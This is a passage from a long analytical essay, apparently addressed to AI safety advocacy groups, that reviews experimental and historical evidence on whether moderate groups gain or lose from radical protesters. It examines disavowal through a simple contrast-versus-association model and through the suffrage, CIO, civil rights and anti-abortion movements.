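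The gain in all these experiments is that moderates did better beside radicals than beside *another moderate group*. A real organisation may instead want to know whether it would do better if the radicals did not exist and it stood alone.

### A blocked motorway and two German newspapers

The British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey the same people before and after. Of those surveyed, 1,415 answered both times. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2024.

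The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth, an older and more conventional environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The UN climate summit COP27 may have caused that rise, since it was in the news during the same fortnight. Social Change Lab relied on stronger evidence, which was that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also came to support and identify with Friends of the Earth more. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support and 0.14 points more identification. COP27 can't easily explain this link, because people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more did not also become more supportive of climate policies.

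The effect was small, though. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points. Multiplying that by 0.09 gives about 0.02 points of extra support for Friends of the Earth, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise over the fortnight. Something else, perhaps the summit, presumably accounts for the rest. Asking people about the two organisations one after the other may also have produced some of the contrast.

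Social Change Lab published its account on the Effective Altruism Forum because it thought the forum's readers, many of whom work on AI safety, were too sceptical of radical tactics. But it also cautioned, importantly for these readers, that the effect may work best in large movements such as the climate movement, where people can much more easily tell the radical faction from the moderate one.

Evidence from a longer period is less favourable to moderates. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments about two climate groups. Fridays for Future mainly held authorised demonstrations, while Last Generation blocked roads without warning and vandalised buildings and artworks. A language model rated how favourable each text was to Fridays for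 Future, and human coders largely agreed with its ratings on a sample.

In the short run, readers' responses split along political lines. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment on Fridays for Future rose by 7% on the website of the left-leaning *Die Zeit* and fell by 5% on that of the right-leaning *Die Welt*. News articles became less favourable to Fridays for Future when it got a lot of coverage itself, but not when Last Generation did. Only because of this difference did they appear to show a gain on both sides.

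None of this turned into a lasting gain. Comments on *Die Zeit*'s site became more favourable to Fridays for Future as coverage accumulated, but the improvement associated with coverage of Last Generation was only half that associated with coverage of Fridays for Future. People who comment under news stories are not typical citizens, and a month's coverage of a group has many causes besides its protests. Still, the split is a reason to doubt Simpson and colleagues' reassuring finding that Republicans and Democrats responded to radicals in the same way. Their participants encountered two unfamiliar groups once, whereas German readers had argued about real groups for years.

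### Judging the movement as a whole

Researchers who ask about the radicals or the whole movement usually find more negative effects. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) described an "activist's dilemma", in which the protests that attract the most attention also lose the most support. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer teaches, they found in six experiments that extreme protests made people identify less with causes including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump.

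A closely related paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, defines extreme tactics broadly, counting inflammatory rhetoric alongside blocking traffic and damaging property. This is about as close as the research comes to harsh but lawful speech, the kind of conduct that divided the two PauseAIs. It does not show how much harm such speech does on its own, let alone whether it harms a more polite group in the same movement.

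Other researchers found that radical protests hurt opinion of the radicals but not of the wider movement. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people chosen to match the political make-up of the United Kingdom. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a property and sprayed paint on it. They thought worse of the disruptive activists, but the researchers found no evidence that they turned against the climate movement or climate action. Similarly, Joly reported that people in Germany disliked mass obstruction by climate activists but did not significantly change their minds about the activists' goals.

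In Barcelona, people did hold the movement responsible. Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) compared people interviewed before and after riots that broke out during a 2016 survey. Support for 15-M, Spain's movement against austerity, fell by 12 percentage points. This is better evidence than reactions to a made-up article, because the violence was real and respondents had learned of it in the ordinary way. But 15-M was a loose movement, and the survey measured support only for the movement as a whole, so it can't show whether people who condemned the riots thought better of some peaceful organisation as a result.

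Much of the disagreement in this research comes from researchers asking about different things. Someone can be furious with the people who blocked her road, still want a carbon tax, and think Friends of the Earth sensible by comparison. Researchers will record a loss if they ask her about the road-blockers, no change if they ask about the tax, and a gain if they ask about Friends of the Earth.

The largest experiment asked about a more moderate group and found no evidence that it benefited from radical protest. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, Fuller and colleagues (2025) tested a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for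 the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

If the sample was divided evenly, each version had about 1,600 readers. That would very probably be enough to detect a gain as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found, so chance is a poor explanation for the different result. The moderate group's gain from contrast seems to depend on the country, the cause or the way people hear about the two groups, and nobody has worked out which.

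The French results are also the most useful for comparing kinds of conduct. Occupying an office and blocking transport are nonviolent lawbreaking and resemble what protesters have done at OpenAI. Damage to infrastructure is more serious, and it reduced support more. The best evidence of a gain for moderates comes from experiments in which the radicals were violent or close to it, perhaps because violence makes the sharpest contrast. It would be rash to infer that an attack on an AI company would help moderate groups, because participants had no reason to suspect the moderates in these stories of being involved, and reporters and police ask about that first after a real attack.

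### Does it help to condemn them?

In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, the moderates said nothing about the radicals. The researchers guessed that an explicit rejection would have strengthened the contrast. Dasch and colleagues called for experiments comparing moderates who distance themselves from radicals with moderates who cooperate with them.

*They're going too far* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, representative in age, gender and region. It used materials adapted from the American climate experiment. Participants read about a moderate group and a neighbouring group that used either moderate or radical tactics. The moderate group either endorsed its neighbour's tactics or distanced itself from them.

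When the moderates distanced themselves from the other group, support for them averaged 4.60 if that group was radical and 3.72 if it was also moderate, a gain of nearly half a standard deviation. When they endorsed the other group, support averaged 3.96 and 3.84, too close to count as a difference. Willingness to act on the moderates' behalf followed the same pattern. The moderates who kept their distance seemed less radical, so people identified with them more.

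The Austrian study is the best evidence that disavowing radicals can win over the public, but it didn't test what happens when moderates stay silent, which is the option AI safety groups choose most often. The American experiments suggest that silence might bring a small gain, less than moderates got from distancing themselves but more than they got from endorsement, which brought none. This ordering is plausible, but it combines studies from different countries, and the French experiment doesn't support the idea of any gain.

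In Austria, moderates who endorsed vandals were about as popular as moderates who endorsed peaceful marchers, but they got no benefit from the contrast with the vandals. A real endorsement could do far more harm, because opponents would repeat it for years and it might come up in court.

The Austrian study also shows that distancing can backfire when the other group is moderate too. Moderates who distanced themselves from such a group were rated less warm than those who endorsed it (4.05 against 4.43) and gained no support. A public rebuke therefore makes most sense when the audience already objects to the radicals' conduct. Outsiders may not object to harsh speech, such as an activist calling an AI researcher a sellout, and may instead find the group that disowns the activist unpleasant.

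A moderate group can reject radicals' methods and still press the grievance behind their protest. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, on a University of Hamburg blog, advises radical and moderate groups to stress similar grievances so that moderates can use the attention radicals attract.

### How many people have to see the difference?

A small model shows how the contrast and association effects trade off. Let *q* be the share of the audience that can tell the moderate group from the radicals. The group gains *c* points of support among those people, through contrast, and loses *a* points among everyone else, through association. Its net change in support is

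*qc* − (1 − *q*)*a*.

The group breaks even when *q* = *a*/(*a* + *c*). If the loss from association equals the gain from contrast, half the audience must see the difference for the group to break even. If the loss is four times the gain, 80% must.

A disavowal that raises *q* by *d* moves people from the side where the group loses to the side where it gains. For each of them, the group stops losing *a* and starts gaining *c*, so the disavowal is worth *d*(*a* + *c*), minus any loss of allies' trust.

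All the numbers in the next table are invented. They are based on three assumptions: being associated with violence hurts moderates far more than being associated with harsh words, half the audience can tell the groups apart, and a disavowal raises this share by ten percentage points.

| Radical ally's conduct | Gain *c* | Loss *a* | Break-even *q* | Net change at *q* = 50% | Value of the disavowal |
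|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh lawful speech | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Nonviolent lawbreaking | 4 | 6 | 60% | −1 | 1.0 |
| Violence | 5 | 20 | 80% | −7.5 | 2.5 |

Suppose the imaginary Safety Forum would give up half a point of public support to stay on speaking terms with Halt's organiser. On these figures, it should stay silent about her insults and condemn violence without hesitation. It should also criticise the blockade, though the benefit only slightly outweighs the loss. Different figures could change which acts it should criticise. But whatever the figures, a disavowal is worth more when the radicals provoke stronger reactions of *either* kind. Even a group that already benefits from the contrast gains by making the difference clearer, as long as some people still miss it.

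The Austrian experiment shows that the model is too simple in at least one way. All participants read about two separately named groups, so *q* should have been close to 100% throughout, yet the moderates gained only when they distanced themselves from the radicals. Knowing that there are two groups is apparently not enough if one applauds the other, so *c* depends on what the moderates say as well as on who can tell the groups apart. Barcelona was close to the opposite extreme. When people judge a movement as one thing, *q* is near zero and the group loses the whole of *a*.

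### Can anyone tell AI safety groups apart?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that AI safety groups cannot separate themselves from radicals as much as moderates need to, because moderates and radicals share funders and staff. A moderate group may truthfully say that it had no part in a blockade, but people will find this harder to believe if the same foundation funds both the group and the blockaders, or if the blockade's organiser used to work for the group.

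Most people will never look up who funds an advocacy group, so the danger comes mainly from opponents who do. Simpson and colleagues expected that if opponents succeeded in linking the two factions, accurately or not, the moderates' gain could shrink or even become a loss. Shared funding would let a lobbyist for an AI company make that link truthfully. Gates's list of grassroots groups has this weakness too, because a hostile writer could easily leave out its disclaimer.

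Leicht's argument fits some pairs of groups better than others. A policy institute and a campaign group may well share donors and former colleagues, but Stop AI is a less natural partner for either because it is hostile to other safety groups. His objection therefore probably applies most to lawful groups, whose radical allies offend by what they say. These groups may also lose fairly little from the association.

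The names make matters worse, because PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race are hard to keep straight even for people who follow the subject. Reporters confused several of them after the attack on Altman's home. The moderates in the experiments were much easier to tell apart from the radicals, since PlanetVeg and SuperGreens sound nothing alike and participants had just read a short article about both. Even so, in Kane's comprehension check, 11 of 127 participants could not identify something PlanetVeg had done, and 17 could not do so for SuperGreens. An AI safety group cannot expect newspaper readers to do better with PauseAI and PauseAI US.

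One objection is that most people have never heard of any of these groups and so cannot confuse them. In Social Change Lab's survey, 92% of respondents had heard of Just Stop Oil after its week of protests on the motorway. No AI protest group is likely to be nearly as well known. If only one person in twenty has heard of a blockade, its effect on a moderate group's public standing is a twentieth of what the model gives.

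The reply is right about the size of the effect today, but it also gives a small group a reason to hesitate before disavowing a blockade, since a statement would publicise it. Take the invented figures for nonviolent lawbreaking and suppose that 5% of the public has heard of the blockade. With *q* at 50%, the moderate group loses one point among those people, or 0.05 points across the whole public. Now suppose its disavowal raises *q* to 55% but doubles the share of the public who have heard, to 10%. The loss among those people falls to half a point, but the total is still 0.05, so the group has lost its ally's trust without reducing the damage to its own standing. This objection doesn't apply after a firebombing that is on every front page, because a statement can hardly add to the audience.

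How well known a group is also affects which studies are the best guide. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that laboratory experiments with invented groups capture people's first reaction to activists they don't know, which may be mostly annoyance. This makes the experiments a weaker guide for a famous group such as Just Stop Oil, but it may be an advantage for AI groups, because nearly everyone will be reacting to them for the first time. However, laboratory participants read a fair description of both the moderates and the radicals, whereas newspaper readers may see the moderates mentioned only in the last line of a story about arrests, or not at all.

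Many officials, AI company staff, reporters and donors already know the groups by name, so *q* may be high among them, and a moderate group can explain itself to a legislator's aide in five minutes. They are also the most likely to know about a shared funder or a former colleague. None of the experiments tested how such people react, although their opinion matters more than the public's to a group that works by briefing legislators and talking to companies.

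## What happened when earlier movements disavowed their radicals?

The experiments measured what people thought of a moderate group minutes after reading about it, but a real group's members, allies and opponents respond to a disavowal over years. Four movements in Britain and the United States show what those responses can be.

Moderates who condemned particular acts of violence generally continued to grow or win laws. The one federation that expelled whole organisations for their politics lost between 750,000 and a million members. Even a clear disavowal did not stop politicians from punishing moderates for what the radicals did next, and some of those politicians knew the two groups were separate.

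### The suffragists: a banquet, then a ban

In October 1906, members of Emmeline Pankhurst's Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU) stood on seats in the lobby of the House of Commons, waved flags and demanded votes for women. Police arrested several of them. Millicent Fawcett, whose National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies relied on meetings, petitions and lobbying, defended the protesters in *The Times* and visited one in prison. On 11 December, she hosted a banquet at the Savoy Hotel for the released prisoners. Murphy, a curator at the LSE Library, reports that 250 people attended and that Fawcett believed the prisoners had "touched the imagination of the country". Members of her organisation criticised her for it.

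Fawcett saw that the militants' arrests were helping her own organisation. Holton (1980), in *Feminism and Democracy*, quotes her telling an international suffrage journal that new members were "pouring into the societies" and that cheques were arriving with them. This is only one leader's impression, but leaders seldom credit a rival for their own organisation's growth without good reason. At this stage the militants were breaking the law without hurting anybody, and the only violence was by stewards and police against them.

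For two years the WSPU and the National Union were close. They held joint processions, and in Edinburgh their branches were almost indistinguishable. Fawcett spoke from a WSPU platform in Glasgow in May 1908 and at one point considered joining. According to Holton, the main obstacle to a merger was the WSPU's election policy. Because the Liberals were in government, the WSPU campaigned against every Liberal candidate, even those who supported women's suffrage. Many of the National Union's leading women were loyal Liberals.

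That summer, militants began breaking windows, partly because it got them arrested quickly, before the police or the crowd could hurt them. In October, Christabel Pankhurst called on supporters to "rush" the House of Commons. The same month, members of the Women's Freedom League, a smaller group that had split from the WSPU, chained themselves to the grille of its Ladies' Gallery. Fawcett was alarmed but still refused to sign another group's letter of censure because she was "disinclined to encourage one set of suffragists to denounce another set".

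Fawcett changed her mind within weeks. In November 1908, the National Union wrote to the newspapers to dissociate itself from the protest in the gallery, and it banned joint membership of militant and law-abiding societies. In October 1909, after more violence, its council resolved that it "strongly condemns the use of violence in political propaganda". The council also protested against the government's handling of the whole suffrage agitation. For years, Fawcett continued to condemn the stone-throwing while blaming ministers for the grievance behind it.

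Some of Fawcett's branches thought the resolution was a mistake. Helena Dowson of the Nottingham society refused to send it to the local press because she expected it to cause so many resignations that the branch could not carry on. Her members distinguished between disapproving of the WSPU's tactics and publicising their disapproval. Dowson also argued that militancy had brought many women into the movement who were now drifting towards lawful work, and that it was unwise to hurry them. Fawcett replied that she was inclined to overlook branches that ignored the resolution.

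Fawcett was stricter in London, where militant sympathisers had tried to take control of the local society's policy. The society began requiring new members to pledge to oppose militant tactics. Over the next three months, 133 members resigned and 293 people joined. Fawcett took this as proof that the society was stronger without "the militants within our gates". The figures suggest that the break did the society little harm, but without figures for an ordinary three months, we can't tell how many of the 293 would have joined anyway.

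The wider organisation grew from 70 affiliated societies in January 1909 to 311 at the end of 1911. Its membership rose by 41% during 1911, from 21,571 to 30,408. Fawcett wrote in her 1920 account of the campaign that by 1914 it had more than 600 societies and was spending over £45,000 a year. The WSPU still raised large sums, but its recruitment seems to have declined.

The disavowal explains only part of the National Union's growth. From 1910, suffragists had a bill with a real chance of passing, which gave ordinary members something to campaign for. The WSPU also suspended its militant tactics for most of 1911, so the National Union had little violence to distance itself from in its best recorded year. By then, a woman who joined the WSPU had to be ready for prison, a hunger strike and forcible feeding, and many who were unwilling to face that would have chosen the National Union whatever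 its council had resolved.

### Lost by fourteen votes

The Conciliation Bill, which would have given the vote to about a million women householders, passed its second reading by 110 votes in 1910 and by 167 in 1911. In November 1911, the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, who opposed women's suffrage, announced a separate bill to give more men the vote, and the WSPU went back to smashing windows.

The militancy alarmed supporters of women's suffrage in Parliament. David Lloyd George, the most powerful of them, called the militants' action "ruinous". He told the editor C. P. Scott that about 60 people under Arthur Henderson, a Labour leader, had been ready to campaign for women's suffrage across the country, but that after the raids "the whole thing came to a dead stop". Another politician reported that a member of the bill's own committee was collecting signatures from colleagues who would oppose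 any such bill if the militancy continued, and had about 20 so far.

These men knew Fawcett, and they knew her organisation had condemned violence for three years. In the last section's model, *q* was close to 100% among them, yet the moderates still lost support. So confusion about who had thrown the stones cannot have caused the damage. Some politicians feared that voters would punish them for rewarding violence, and others, as Fawcett complained, wanted an excuse to break a promise. A disavowal can correct a mistake about who did what, but it does little to counter either motive.

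Lloyd George had complained to Fawcett, who told him that she condemned the raids as much as he did, and that appealing to the WSPU's leaders was useless because other suffragists had tried repeatedly and failed. She asked him instead to remove the cause of the disorder.

The bill lost on 28 March 1912. According to a press cable printed as *Women's Franchise*, the vote was 222 to 208, and 41 Irish Nationalists (Holton counts 35) opposed the bill so that the government would not have to provide the week of parliamentary time it had promised. The Irish did not want to endanger the government that was about to give them Home Rule, and rumours had spread that Asquith would resign if the bill passed.

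Holton thinks the bill might well have passed if the WSPU had kept its truce. The historian Robert Tombs attributes the failure of the suffrage bills to a reaction against suffragette violence, Irish opposition and Liberal fears of adding Conservative voters. The margin was so small that several explanations could each account for the defeat on their own. By Fawcett's count, 22 Liberals, 12 Nationalists and 8 Conservatives who had earlier supported the bill voted against it, and it would have passed if any one of those groups had kept to its earlier vote. Fawcett also wrote that Labour could have saved the bill, since 13 of its MPs were away because of a coal strike, but by these figures their votes would have left it one short.

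It is equally reasonable to blame militancy or Irish politics for the moderates' defeat in this vote. If militancy was to blame, the National Union's disavowal of it failed when it was most needed.

The disavowal may have helped more after the defeat. *Notes and Comments* (1912), in the National Union's newspaper, The Common Cause, called the defeat vexatious but "not a disaster". In May, the Union agreed to support Labour candidates because Labour was the only party that had made women's suffrage part of its programme. Members subscribed £2,000 on the spot. Over two years, the Union applied this policy in ten by-elections. Labour won none of them, but six seats passed from the Liberals to the Conservatives. Fawcett's allies believed party managers treated them with more respect as a result.

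Even so, the Labour leader Ramsay MacDonald worried that his party would look like a tool of the suffragists. He would presumably have worried more if the National Union had honoured the window-breakers as it had honoured the prisoners of 1906, especially after October 1912, when the WSPU began to attack Labour candidates too. But Labour's own commitment to women's suffrage and the suffragists' anger with the Liberals explain the pact well enough. Although the National Union rejected the WSPU's violence, it had in effect adopted a version of one of the WSPU's better ideas, its old policy of making the government lose elections.

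The public was slower than ministers to tell the groups apart. In the summer of 1913, nearly five years after the first disavowal, the National Union marched to London from all over the country. Villagers greeted the marchers warmly once they learned that the marchers were not militants, but crowds in some towns refused to believe it and threw dead rats and rotten eggs. Afterwards, the Home Secretary told a deputation that their methods had helped their cause, and Asquith urged them to carry on as they were. Neither gave them the vote. Parliament granted it to some women in 1918, by which time the war had changed much else too.

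### The unions that the CIO expelled

The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO) was the more militant of the two American trade union federations, and Communists had helped build it. The Encyclopedia of Cleveland History's *CIO "Purge" Convention* describes how the CIO's president, Philip Murray, told 12 left-wing unions in May 1949 to follow the federation's anti-Communist policy or face expulsion. At the convention that autumn, delegates barred Communists and fascists from office and expelled two unions, including the United Electrical Workers, the CIO's third largest. According to *CIO Anticommunist Drive*, the CIO expelled nine more unions within a year.

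No one accused these unions of violence. Haskell (1950) reported in *Latest CIO Expulsions Plus Similar Case in AFL Throw Spotlight on Purge* that the only charge against the four unions expelled early that year was that the Communist Party dominated them and that they followed its policies. Haskell wrote for a Trotskyist newspaper that disliked both the Communist Party and the purge. On his account, the CIO was distancing itself from an allegiance, which doesn't really fit any of the three kinds of conduct that matter for AI safety groups.

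The CIO was also under legal pressure. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 required union officers to swear that they were not Communists. *Labor in McCarthyism & Red Scare*, a Shmoop study guide, explains that if they refused, their union lost its right to a hearing before the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protected unions against employers. A federation that kept such unions risked its own standing. Murray's choice was much less free than Fawcett's, and he could expect mostly protection from the government and far less benefit from public approval.

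The CIO lost many members when it expelled the 11 unions. *CIO Anticommunist Drive* puts their membership at about a million, while the publisher's description of Rosswurm's *The CIO's Left-Led Unions* gives 750,000. The expelled unions went on representing workers, and the CIO tried to win those workers back. It chartered a rival electrical union within days, and *Union Expelled by C.I.O*, a news report from that week, said that the rival's leader, James Carey, would ask employers to break their contracts with the expelled union.

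The fight for members had turned violent even before the expulsions. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2019) describes a contest in April 1949 among iron miners at Red Mountain, Alabama, between the CIO's steelworkers and Mine, Mill, one of the unions the CIO would expel. The steelworkers' side, supposedly the moderate one, beat Maurice Travis, a leader of Mine, Mill, and he lost an eye. The steelworkers won by 463 votes out of about 5,000. The vote split along racial lines. Nearly all of the 2,000 Black miners voted for Mine, Mill, so very few of the white miners can have done so.

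The CIO also lost some of its more effective unions. *Left Out* (Stepan-Norris and Zeitlin, 2002) compared contracts that local unions had won in California and found that those won by Communist-led unions were more likely to limit management's powers and preserve the right to strike. It also found that the Communist-led unions were more egalitarian on race and sex. These findings are serious evidence against the assumption that a movement's radicals are its least competent members. They don't show that the expulsions made contracts worse, because the unions that stayed may have bargained just as they would have anyway.

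*CIO Anticommunist Drive* attributes the end of the federation's growth to the conflict, which it says also paved the way for the 1955 merger with its older rival, the American Federation of Labor. Koch, in *Anti-Communism in the American Labor Movement*, likewise treats the expulsions as decisive for the CIO's later character. Both may be right, but Taft-Hartley made organising harder for every union, and the Cold War would have hurt a federation that kept its Communists. The expulsions should be compared with what would have happened if the CIO had refused to expel anyone and accepted the legal consequences. It might have kept its million members for a year or two before losing them in court.

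### Black Power and the leader who did not sign

In the summer of 1966, Stokely Carmichael, chairman of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), made "Black Power" a fiercely contested political slogan. Some people heard it as a call for violence, others as a call to vote together. That September, Rustin wrote in *Black Power and Coalition Politics* (1966) that the debate threatened to wreck the civil rights movement. He put Carmichael and Floyd McKissick of the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) on one side, and Martin Luther King, Roy Wilkins of the NAACP and Whitney Young of the Urban League on the other.

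In October, Wilkins, Young and other established leaders published "Crisis and Commitment", a statement that rejected violence and rioting and committed them to integration and to working with white allies. The umbrella body for nine national Jewish organisations and 79 local councils immediately endorsed it and promised "full cooperation" in building a coalition, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *NCRAC Endorses Stand of Negro Leaders Opposing Black Power Cry*. Some allies had not needed the reassurance. The same report quoted an Orthodox rabbi, Emanuel Rackman, who thought that the advocates of Black Power meant the power of the vote and that Jews should not make too much of the advocates' wish to run their own movement.

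King said he agreed with the statement's principles, but he did not sign it and refused to help exclude the Black Power groups from the movement. Nine months later, during the Detroit riot, he joined Wilkins, Young and A. Philip Randolph in signing an appeal against the riots, *Rights Leaders' Appeal* (King, Randolph and colleagues, 1967). He was willing to condemn burning and killing, and to argue against the Black Power slogan, without expelling the people who used it.

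That position is attractive for a moderate group because it is precise and leaves room for reconciliation, but it is also easy to misunderstand. Someone who read in October that the other leaders had signed and King had not could have concluded that he was wavering, and only a very well-known leader can count on newspapers to print his reasons.

The best evidence in the civil rights case concerns funding, although it rests on the worst data. Herbert Haines, who named the radical flank effect, collected figures on what seven civil rights organisations received from outsiders such as foundations, churches, companies and the government between 1952 and 1970. According to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan's (1990) review of Haines's 1988 book, outside income for the moderate organisations generally rose from 1957, and income for the movement as a whole rose dramatically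 in the 1960s. Income for SNCC and CORE, the most radical of the seven, fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding.

Morgan points out that 46% of the income figures are estimated or missing, and that Haines left out the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, whose growing appeal is part of his argument. His overall trends could be right even if the figures contain a good deal of error, because the movement's income did rise sharply. But the figures are too unreliable to show small changes from one year to the next, which anyone would need to detect the effect of a single statement.

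The dates are a bigger problem for using Haines's figures as evidence about disavowal. The moderates' income began to rise nine years before "Crisis and Commitment", before Black Power was widely known. For much of that period, the radicals who frightened donors into supporting the NAACP were young people holding nonviolent but illegal sit-ins at segregated lunch counters, and moderate organisations helped defend them in court. SNCC's and CORE's losses had also begun before the statement. SNCC came out against the Vietnam War in January 1966, which gave some donors a separate reason to leave.

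People at the time noticed a contrast effect. Time's *Races* reported that moderates acknowledged white audiences became more receptive to them with every incendiary statement from Black Power advocates. Young disliked being called a moderate, but he still drew a contrast with the radicals, saying the real difference was between responsibility and irresponsibility.

The Ford Foundation's grants show how hard it is to separate this effect from other causes. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% of Ford's domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970. The centre links the change to new leadership and pressure from staff. Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement* reports that by far the largest grants went to the Urban League and the NAACP, and that a Ford officer spoke of favouring "rational" and "constructive" programmes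 over "the man in the street". Ford may have spent more because of its new leaders and chosen these groups because it feared radicals, and neither explanation depends on what the moderates had said about Carmichael.

The laws are no better as evidence. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965, both before the statement. It passed the Fair Housing Act in April 1968, days after King's murder, when riots had broken out in over a hundred cities.

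### After the clinic killings

On 10 March 1993, an anti-abortion activist shot and killed David Gunn, a doctor, outside a clinic in Pensacola, Florida. In July 1994, Paul Hill killed another doctor and his escort in the same city, and in December John Salvi killed two receptionists at clinics in Brookline, Massachusetts.

The National Right to Life Committee, the largest anti-abortion organisation, condemned the killings, as did the Catholic bishops. They were rejecting violence by people they did not control, much as PauseAI did after the attack on Sam Altman's home. Randall Terry, the founder of Operation Rescue, which had blockaded clinics across the country, was less clear. After Gunn's death, he said he grieved for Gunn but also for the thousands of children he accused Gunn of murdering. Hill had circulated a declaration defending the killing of abortion doctors, which about thirty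 people signed.

A condemnation followed by "but" is hard to believe, and opponents treated Terry's statement as representative of what the movement thought. They also argued that if an organisation calls abortion murder for twenty years, somebody will eventually act on it. The organisations could truthfully reply that almost nobody who used the word had ever hurt anyone. Advocates who warn that AI may kill everybody could face the same accusation and give the same reply.

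Some opponents of abortion did more than issue statements. After the Brookline shootings, Boston's archbishop, Cardinal Bernard Law, asked Catholics to stop holding vigils outside clinics, though Cardinal John O'Connor of New York declined to make the same request. Three anti-abortion leaders in Boston held secret talks with three abortion-rights leaders for over five years. When a Virginia minister who defended the killings planned to come to Massachusetts, the head of the state's main anti-abortion group told him he was not welcome.

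In May 1994, President Clinton signed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, which made it a federal crime to use force, threats or physical obstruction against people entering a clinic. A first offence of peaceful obstruction carries up to six months in prison, less than for violence but enough to discourage people who had expected a night in jail. Mass blockades, which had led to thousands of arrests in the late 1980s, became rare.

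The killings surely helped the bill through Congress, but they did not prompt it. Its sponsors introduced it in the House in February 1993, a month before Gunn died, in response to the blockades and to a Supreme Court ruling that an older civil rights law did not apply to such protests. The moderates' condemnations did not prevent the law, and there is no reason to think they could have.

The lawful wing of the movement recovered quickly. Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, and by the end of 1995 both had voted to ban a late abortion procedure that the National Right to Life Committee had made its main target. Clinton vetoed that ban, but George W. Bush signed another in 2003, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2007. In 2022, the court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had made abortion a constitutional right. Legislators could hardly have worked so openly with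 the committee in 1995 if they had believed it approved of murder. But the committee already had decades of friendships in Congress, and most of the rest of the movement's success came from the elections and later court appointments.

### Early or late, acts or people

| Movement | When moderates spoke | What they rejected | Who believed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| British suffrage | Three years after militancy began, but within months of the first broken windows | A particular protest and joint membership, then violence in general | Ministers and many villagers, but not some town crowds |
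| US labour | After more than ten years of working together | Whole unions, for their politics | Almost everyone, since the CIO gave up so many members |
| US civil rights | Within months of the slogan | Violence, rioting and separatism (King would not reject the people) | Many white allies, some of whom had not been worried |
| US anti-abortion | Soon after each killing | The killings, and sometimes people who defended them | Sympathetic legislators, but few opponents |

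Disavowing radicals early seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Fawcett praised militants in 1906 and condemned them in 1908, and no one seems to have held her earlier praise against her for long, because she could say that the militants had changed their behaviour. The CIO couldn't say this about its Communists, who had been Communists all along, so expelling them in 1949 looked like a response to pressure, which it partly was. A moderate AI group that tolerates blockades today could give Fawcett's explanation if the blockaders turned to arson, but not if it denounced them for opinions they had always held.

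Whom or what the moderates disavowed mattered more. Moderates who condemned an act could still work with anyone who gave it up, and some people did, such as Dowson's former militants in Nottingham. An organisation that rejects people or their beliefs leaves them no way back unless they recant, and it may end up competing with them for members, as the CIO did. PauseAI's break with the leaders of PauseAI US resembles the CIO's disavowal more than Fawcett's, although PauseAI named only the leaders and had no power to expel anyone.

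The most convincing disavowals were those that required a group to give something up. An official learns little from a statement, because any group can issue one, but learns more if the group has banned joint membership or called off its own lawful vigils. But a group can easily give up more than being believed is worth to it, and the CIO very likely did.

None of this shows that disavowal caused what followed. Moderates usually disavow radicals just after the radicals have done something alarming, so any benefit from the disavowal is hard to separate from the harm done by the act. Support that falls after a disavowal might have fallen further without it. The National Union's support rose, but perhaps only because women's suffrage was becoming more popular, and there is no way to know what would have happened if Fawcett had stayed silent in 1909.

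Four movements are also too few to separate the effects of their many differences. Timing, target and credibility alone make eight combinations if each has only two values, and four movements can cover at most half of them. The movements also differed in country, decade, the kind of radical and the laws they faced. All four are famous and well documented, whereas a small group that denounced its radicals, lost its volunteers and closed within a year would probably not appear on anyone's list. A fair comparison would need to include such failures, as well as movements whose moderates refused to disavow anyone, as Hong Kong's did in 2019, or worked with their radicals for a time, as the Haganah did with the more violent Irgun in British-ruled Palestine.

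Single cases can at least refute sweeping claims. The London suffragists gained more members than they lost in the months after they shut out militants, so disavowal does not always shrink an organisation. It does not always protect one either. The National Union had condemned violence for more than two years when its bill failed in 1912, and its supporters in Parliament still blamed the window-breakers for the defeat.

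## What happened when moderates refused to disavow?

Some movements have agreed in advance that moderates will not condemn their radicals. This is still tacit tolerance, but the agreement usually requires something of the radicals in return.

The most striking example is Hong Kong in 2019, where moderates and militants stayed together through six months of worsening violence and kept the support of most of the public, in large part because the government was unpopular and the police were distrusted. Moderate AI safety groups don't have these advantages, so they could not expect silence about violence to work as well for them. Silence about peaceful blockades depends much less on such advantages to work.

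### Four rules for a convention

In February 2008, groups planning to protest at that year's Republican National Convention in St Paul, Minnesota, agreed on four rules called the St Paul Principles. Some were anarchist groups that wanted to blockade the convention, and others were organising a march with a permit. *Going It Alone* (2009), an account by the anarchist collective CrimethInc., reproduces the text of the rules. The table shows what they meant in practice for each side.

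| Principle | Radicals had to | Moderates had to | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
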